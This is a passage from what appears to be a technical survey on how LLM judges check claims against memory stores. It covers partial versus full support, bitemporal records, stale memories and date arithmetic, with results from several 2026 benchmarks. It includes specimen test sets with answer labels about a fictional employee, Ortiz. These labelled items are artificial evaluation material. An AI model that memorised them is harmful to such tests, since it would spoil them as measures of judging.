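| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |

The three models are nearly equal if partial support counts, but Claude Opus 5 is about 40 points behind the other two if only full support counts. Most of that gap came from poorly chosen quotations rather than invented claims, since the same guideline sections often contained the missing support. A gate that checks only the quotations would withhold many claims that the store supports. The audit of QEMem's evidence claims found a similarly large difference between partial and full support.

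The definition of "partial" support also matters. In the judge prompt for *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing scientific surveys, "partially supported" includes claims that overstate the cited paper. The reported support rate combines partial and full support, so an overstated claim can raise it. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes an entry in a research competition whose task separates direct support from partial overstatement. A gate needs that distinction because it can often repair an overstated claim by restoring a "may" or a missing condition.

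Two judges may also apply different standards that nobody chose. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compares two judges on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and a language-model judge marked 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked by both. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote among several judges would not settle which standard is right, because there would still be no known correct labels to compare it with. The operator has to choose a policy and label examples according to it before testing any judge.

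### A specimen test set for implication

The scoring is the same as for the negation set, but here every row pairs a supported claim with an unsupported one, so a judge that accepts everything or rejects everything fails every row. The labels follow the inferential policy.

| What the pair tests | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Combining records | Record 4, and a record that Ortiz was on the Porto staff throughout October 2026. Claim: Ortiz completed fire training in October 2026. **Supported** | Record 4, and a record that Ortiz left the Porto staff in August 2026. Same claim. **Not established** |
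| Cause | Record: Ortiz transferred to Porto because she had received a promotion. Claim: A promotion was a reason for Ortiz's transfer. **Supported** | Record 2, and a record that Ortiz received a promotion on 1 June 2026. Same claim. **Not established** |
| Less prominent part | Records 2 and 3. Claim: Ortiz, who is not authorised to approve refunds, transferred to Porto in June 2026. **Supported** | Records 2 and 3. Claim: Ortiz, who is authorised to approve refunds, transferred to Porto in June 2026. **Contradicted** |
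| "Some" | Record 4. Claim: Some of the Porto staff completed fire training in October 2026. **Supported** | Record: Some of the Porto staff completed fire training. Claim: Some of the Porto staff did not complete fire training. **Not established** |
| Certainty | Record: The new rota may have reduced overtime in Porto. Claim: the same sentence. **Supported** | Same record. Claim: The new rota reduced overtime in Porto. **Not established** |
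| Order | Records 2 and 4. Claim: Ortiz transferred to Porto before the staff there completed their October 2026 fire training. **Supported** | Records 2 and 4. Claim: Ortiz transferred to Porto after the staff there completed their October 2026 fire training. **Contradicted** |
| Totals | Record: Lisbon has 30 staff and Porto has 12, and nobody belongs to both. Claim: The two offices have 42 staff in total. **Supported** | Record: Lisbon has 30 staff and Porto has 12. Same claim. **Not established** |

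An operator who prefers the strict policy would need to change four of these labels. The supported claims about combining records, "some", order and totals follow from the records, but none restates a record, so a strict judge should reject them.

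## Can judges tell whether a claim was true at the time it refers to?

On 1 December 2025, record 1 supported the claim that Dana Ortiz works in Lisbon. A judge that compares the claim with the record but ignores dates will still accept the claim a year later, when it is false.

### Four dates

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two times for every record. Validity time is when the fact held in the world, and recording time is when the store held that version of the record. A judge also needs the date of the question and the period the claim refers to. "Ortiz works in Lisbon" refers to the day of the question. "Ortiz worked in Lisbon in April 2025" refers to April 2025, so the verdict doesn't depend on when someone asks.

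Suppose the clerk entered Ortiz's transfer nine days late, on 10 June 2026. A store that keeps both times would then hold three rows:

| Office | Held from | Held until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 3 March 2025 | open | 3 March 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Lisbon | 3 March 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | open |
| Porto | 1 June 2026 | open | 10 June 2026 | open |

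The Lisbon post ends on 1 June, not 10 June. *SodaMem* (2026) uses the same rule, closing an old fact when the new one took effect. *TOKI* (2026) defines a view of such a store at two dates. If a fact $f$ held from $a_f$ to $b_f$, and the store held that row from $r_f$ to $d_f$, then

$$\text{asof}(R, t_v, t_s) = \{f \in R : a_f \le t_v < b_f \ \text{ and } \ r_f \le t_s < d_f\}$$

A view of the store contains the facts that held at time $t_v$ according to the store as it stood at time $t_s$. If a user asked on 5 June where Ortiz worked and the assistant said Lisbon, the answer was false but supported, because the view with both times set to 5 June gives Lisbon. Today's store gives Porto for 5 June, so an evaluator who checked the old answer against it would wrongly count the answer as ungrounded.

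*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason to keep old rows: the two times show whether a fact was later replaced or was never true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that merging near-duplicate facts to save space made its system worse than plain search at recalling facts that had not changed. The system's final version keeps near-duplicates and only marks contradicted facts as superseded.

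### Which rule lets the assistant say "works in Porto"?

Records 1 and 2 report events, and neither gives an end date. The table above turns them into periods by making two assumptions.

One assumption is that an employee belongs to a single office at a time. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, call this kind of constraint a temporal functional dependency. A country, for example, has one president at any moment, though the president changes over time. If a judge assumes this about offices, the transfer ends the Lisbon post; otherwise, the claim "works in Lisbon" is not established.

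The same assumption determines when old and new records conflict. In *TOKI*, two facts contradict each other if they give different values for the same attribute of the same subject and their validity periods overlap. The Lisbon and Porto periods don't overlap, so both records can be correct. But *TOKI* treats penicillin and amoxicillin as contradictory entries for one patient's medication, although a patient can take two drugs at once. An operator should therefore decide for each field whether it can hold more than one value at a time.

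The other assumption is persistence, meaning that a post continues until the store records its end. This local closed-world assumption is reasonable only if the company records every transfer and departure. The assistant needs it to conclude from record 2 that Ortiz works in Porto today. Otherwise, the assistant can say only that she transferred to Porto on 1 June 2026 and that the store records no later change.

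Kim and colleagues' databases mark a current fact by leaving its end date empty, so a fact counts as current until someone enters an end date. An empty end date can mean that a person still holds the job or that nobody has recorded their departure. If the company takes up to two weeks to enter departures, the store is better evidence of where Ortiz worked in mid-November than of where she works today. "According to the records on 1 December, she works in Porto" is therefore a safer answer than "She works in Porto."

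### When the list of replacements has gaps

Many stores also give each record a status, such as "current" or "replaced". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests what judges do when that status is wrong. It uses internet standards, which are published as numbered documents called RFCs. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so the researchers didn't have to label the correct answers themselves. For each of 48 replacements, they asked which RFC specified a technology on a given date, and wrote four kinds of answer.

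| Item | What the answer cites | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, on a date after its replacement | No |
| Control | The new document, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old document, on a date before its replacement | Yes |
| Decoy | An older document from another pair, which a newer one updates but does not replace | Yes |

A judge that flags every old citation fails the date controls, and one that flags a citation whenever a newer document exists on the subject fails the decoys. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

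The judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults when given a status line from the correct index. A simple lookup would have caught all of them. The researchers then removed half the links from the record, so its status line wrongly listed those replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught. In the last three columns, the researchers changed only how they presented the damaged record.

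| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | As an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors when the "in force" line was added, even though the judges still had both texts. When they missed an error, they almost always passed the answer without raising any problem. The wording "no replacement recorded" is literally true even when the record has gaps, but it helped the judges catch few of the errors they had missed. The losses recurred when the researchers removed a second random set of 24 links, half of which were also in the first set.

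When warned that the record was incomplete, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, though Claude had lost only eight and its recovery was not statistically significant. The warning also brought back false alarms. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | As an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
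| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The status line was correct for every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts had no reason to flag more decoys after the warning. The researchers conclude that Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. In a later run, the judges could report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini did so on 14 of the 24 faults and the others on three or fewer, so only Gemini had earlier failed to report disagreements largely because of the answer format.

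The researchers do not claim that judges in general defer to records, and they cannot say why these four did. Trusting a lookup that comes with no warning is defensible. The study used one collection and gave the judges abstracts instead of full documents. It also removed links at random, while real records tend to have gaps in particular places, such as recent changes. Because there were so few faults, the results also depend on which links were missing. In a pilot with a different set of missing links, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts.

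The test may also be easier than checking a company's records, because a new RFC usually repeats much of the title and abstract of the one it replaces. Of the 15 replacements with clearly different titles, Claude caught seven from the texts alone and Gemma caught two. A record that Ortiz transferred to Porto may look even less like a new version of the record that she joined Lisbon.

If record 1 kept the status "current" after the transfer, a judge might accept "works in Lisbon" even when shown record 2. Computing the status from the dates of both records would avoid this. An operator who relies on a status field should remove some links and test the judge again, with date controls. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults from the texts, but objected to 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those objections to five.

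### Do agents notice that a memory has expired?

Often no record announces that an older one has ended. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind, each inside a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the change has a knock-on effect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Each scenario has three questions:

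- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a bicycle maintenance plan?
- **Ordinary request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of responses that took account of the change. The first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute, and the second is for knock-on changes. The judge, a small Gemini model, agreed with people on 95.8% of the responses they checked.

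| System | Direct | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
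| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an expired memory when asked about it directly, but usually accepted a question that assumed the memory was still true. Similarly, if a user asked, "Since Ortiz works in Lisbon, who can cover for her there?", the assistant might list the Lisbon staff correctly without mentioning that Ortiz no longer works there. A release gate should check what the user's question assumes as well as what the answer states.

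LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but still failed 99% of those, so finding the new statement is not enough. Part of the problem began when LightMem wrote to memory. In 60.5% of cases, the old statement was among the top three entries it retrieved when the new one arrived, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

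Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMem, decides at that stage whether each affected memory still holds, has expired, needs a new value or has become uncertain. It also checks related topics, so it reviews the cycling memory after learning of a broken leg. With the same underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It still did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests about changes to the same attribute.

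Every scenario contains an expired memory, so the scores don't measure how often a system would discard a valid one. Each of the 100 cases in *PACMI* (2026) includes a related memory that is still valid and a question about the past.

Some changes in *STALE* are also likely rather than entailed. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the correct response is to treat the Portland memory as expired. But the user could be travelling. Under the closed-world rule, the assistant should stop asserting that the user lives in Portland but should not assert that the user has moved.

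### When the newest record should not win

Many systems resolve conflicts between records by choosing the newest. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) separates finding the relevant records from applying that rule. It uses a benchmark of numbered facts in which a higher number means a newer fact. GPT-4o-mini received the same ten search results under each method. It either answered directly or first listed every fact that matched the question, and then either the model or a program picked the newest.

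| Method | Correct, average over four store sizes | Correct, largest store |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| List the matches, then the model picks | 76.0% | 82% |
| List the matches, then code picks | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came with the listing step, and replacing the model with code added only two points. The direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, so listing may not account for all of that gain. Still, code applies the rule the same way every time, and anyone can inspect it.

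The gain disappeared on 45 questions about changed facts in ordinary conversations, where the listing method got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the listing method's errors was on a question about the state before the current one. "Where did Ortiz work before Porto?" is the same kind of question, since its answer is the second-newest office. "Newest" must also refer to validity time, because a 2024 contract scanned into the store tomorrow would be the latest entry even though it records an older fact.

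Models can prefer newer information without any such rule. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on Chinese court cases decided after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Which law applies generally depends on when the events took place. All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Not knowing the statutes explains little of this gap, since the models correctly identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time.

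A reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to nearly 50%, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 2% to about 11%. Although the models were answering legal questions rather than judging claims, these results give an operator good reason to state the claim's period in the judge's prompt and to test whether that is enough.

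### What code can check

Once the periods are explicit dates, comparing them is simple arithmetic. The claim "Ortiz worked in Lisbon throughout April 2025" is supported only if her Lisbon post began by 1 April and ended on or after 30 April. TDBench, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, expresses the 13 possible relations between two periods as database conditions, including "before", "during", "overlap" and "contain". Models given the relevant database rows in the prompt struggled most with "contain" and "overlap", which code handles exactly.

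TDBench also checks the dates a model gives with its answer. On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models from 2025 or earlier gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but got both the answer and the date right only 35.2% of the time. One model correctly answered that a Korean dance was on UNESCO's heritage list, but dated the listing to 2019 instead of 2009. A judge that checks only the main fact would miss this error. The unsupported details in QEMem's evidence claims also included added dates.

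A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged these dates. Kim and colleagues checked 130 of its verdicts by hand and found that 91.1% were accurate, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. GPT-4o reached 95.5%. Most of the DeepSeek model's errors came from checking an end date when only the start mattered, or from failing to match "April 1993" with 28 April 1993. Code could avoid both errors if a model first extracted the dates and labelled each as a start or an end.

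Converting relative dates to calendar dates takes both a model and code. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) uses a model to find phrases such as "within five weeks" and code to do all the calendar arithmetic from the date of the visit. In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the model write a short program that computes the date. Model errors reported in *ContextFact* (2026) show why code should do the calculation. GPT-4.1-mini converted "next month" to August in a conversation on 14 August 2023. Qwen3.5-27B converted "last week" to 27 August 2022 in a conversation on 3 August 2023.

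### What still needs a judge

Code can't convert "next month" to a calendar month without a date to count from. That is usually the date of the message, but someone has to notice when the speaker is counting from another event. The annotation rules in *DyadMem* (2026) require conversion when there is a reliable starting date and allow vague words such as "recently" when there isn't. They forbid adding a date, or a word such as "currently", that the conversation didn't contain. An undated note that Ortiz's review is "next month" therefore can't support a claim that the review is in a particular month.

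Judging how long a state lasts is harder, because often no record gives its end. A job may last for years, while a broken leg or a period of leave is much shorter. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a strong judge can miss errors of this kind. A model extracted 15,891 events from 52 hospital discharge summaries and assigned each a date or a label such as "before admission". People working with clinicians found 608 timing errors, and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 602.

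The judge's total nearly matched the human total, but the two sets of errors were different. People identified 175 cases in which the model had put a date on a lasting fact, mostly a drug that the patient already took at home. The judge missed 169 of them. Most of the 200 errors that only the judge reported concerned date ranges or dates that it marked as too vague. An operator who compared only the totals would have missed this, which is another reason to label individual claims.

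An operator can reduce the guesswork by setting a rule for each kind of record. A record that someone holds a post might count until a later record ends it, while a record of leave would count only until its stated end date. Code can then apply these rules, and the judge only has to decide which kind of record it has and whether a new event ends an old state.

### A specimen test set for time

The labels assume that an employee has one office at a time and that the store records every change of office. They also assume that leave does not continue without a stated end. As in the earlier sets, a judge passes a row only if both verdicts are right. A judge that ignores dates or accepts only the newest office fails the first row.

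| What the pair tests | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the claim | Records 1 and 2. Claim: Ortiz worked in Lisbon on 1 December 2025. **Supported** | Records 1 and 2. Claim: Ortiz worked in Lisbon on 1 December 2026. **Contradicted** |
| Replacement or addition | Record 1, and a record that Ortiz began advising Porto from the Lisbon office on 1 June 2026. Claim: Ortiz worked in Lisbon on 1 December 2026. **Supported** | Records 1 and 2. Same claim. **Contradicted** |
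| Outdated status | Record 1, marked "current", with no later record. Claim: Ortiz worked in Lisbon on 1 December 2026. **Supported** | Record 1, marked "current", and record 2. Same claim. **Contradicted** |
| Recording time | Record 2, first entered on 10 June 2026. Claim: Ortiz worked in Porto on 5 June 2026. **Supported** | Same record. Claim: The store already listed Ortiz's transfer on 5 June 2026. **Contradicted** |
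| Whole period | Records 1 and 2. Claim: Ortiz worked in Lisbon throughout April 2025. **Supported** | Records 1 and 2. Claim: Ortiz worked in Lisbon throughout 2025. **Contradicted** |
| Precision | Record 2. Claim: Ortiz transferred to Porto in June 2026. **Supported** | Record: Ortiz transferred to Porto in June 2026. Claim: Ortiz transferred to Porto on 1 June 2026. **Not established** |
| Relative date | A message dated 14 August 2026: "Dana's review is planned for next month." Claim: Ortiz's review was planned for September 2026. **Supported** | The same message without a date. Same claim. **Not established** |
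| Implied duration | Record: Ortiz was on leave from 16 to 27 November 2026. Claim: Ortiz was on leave on 26 November 2026. **Supported** | Record: Ortiz began a period of leave on 16 November 2026. Same claim. **Not established** |
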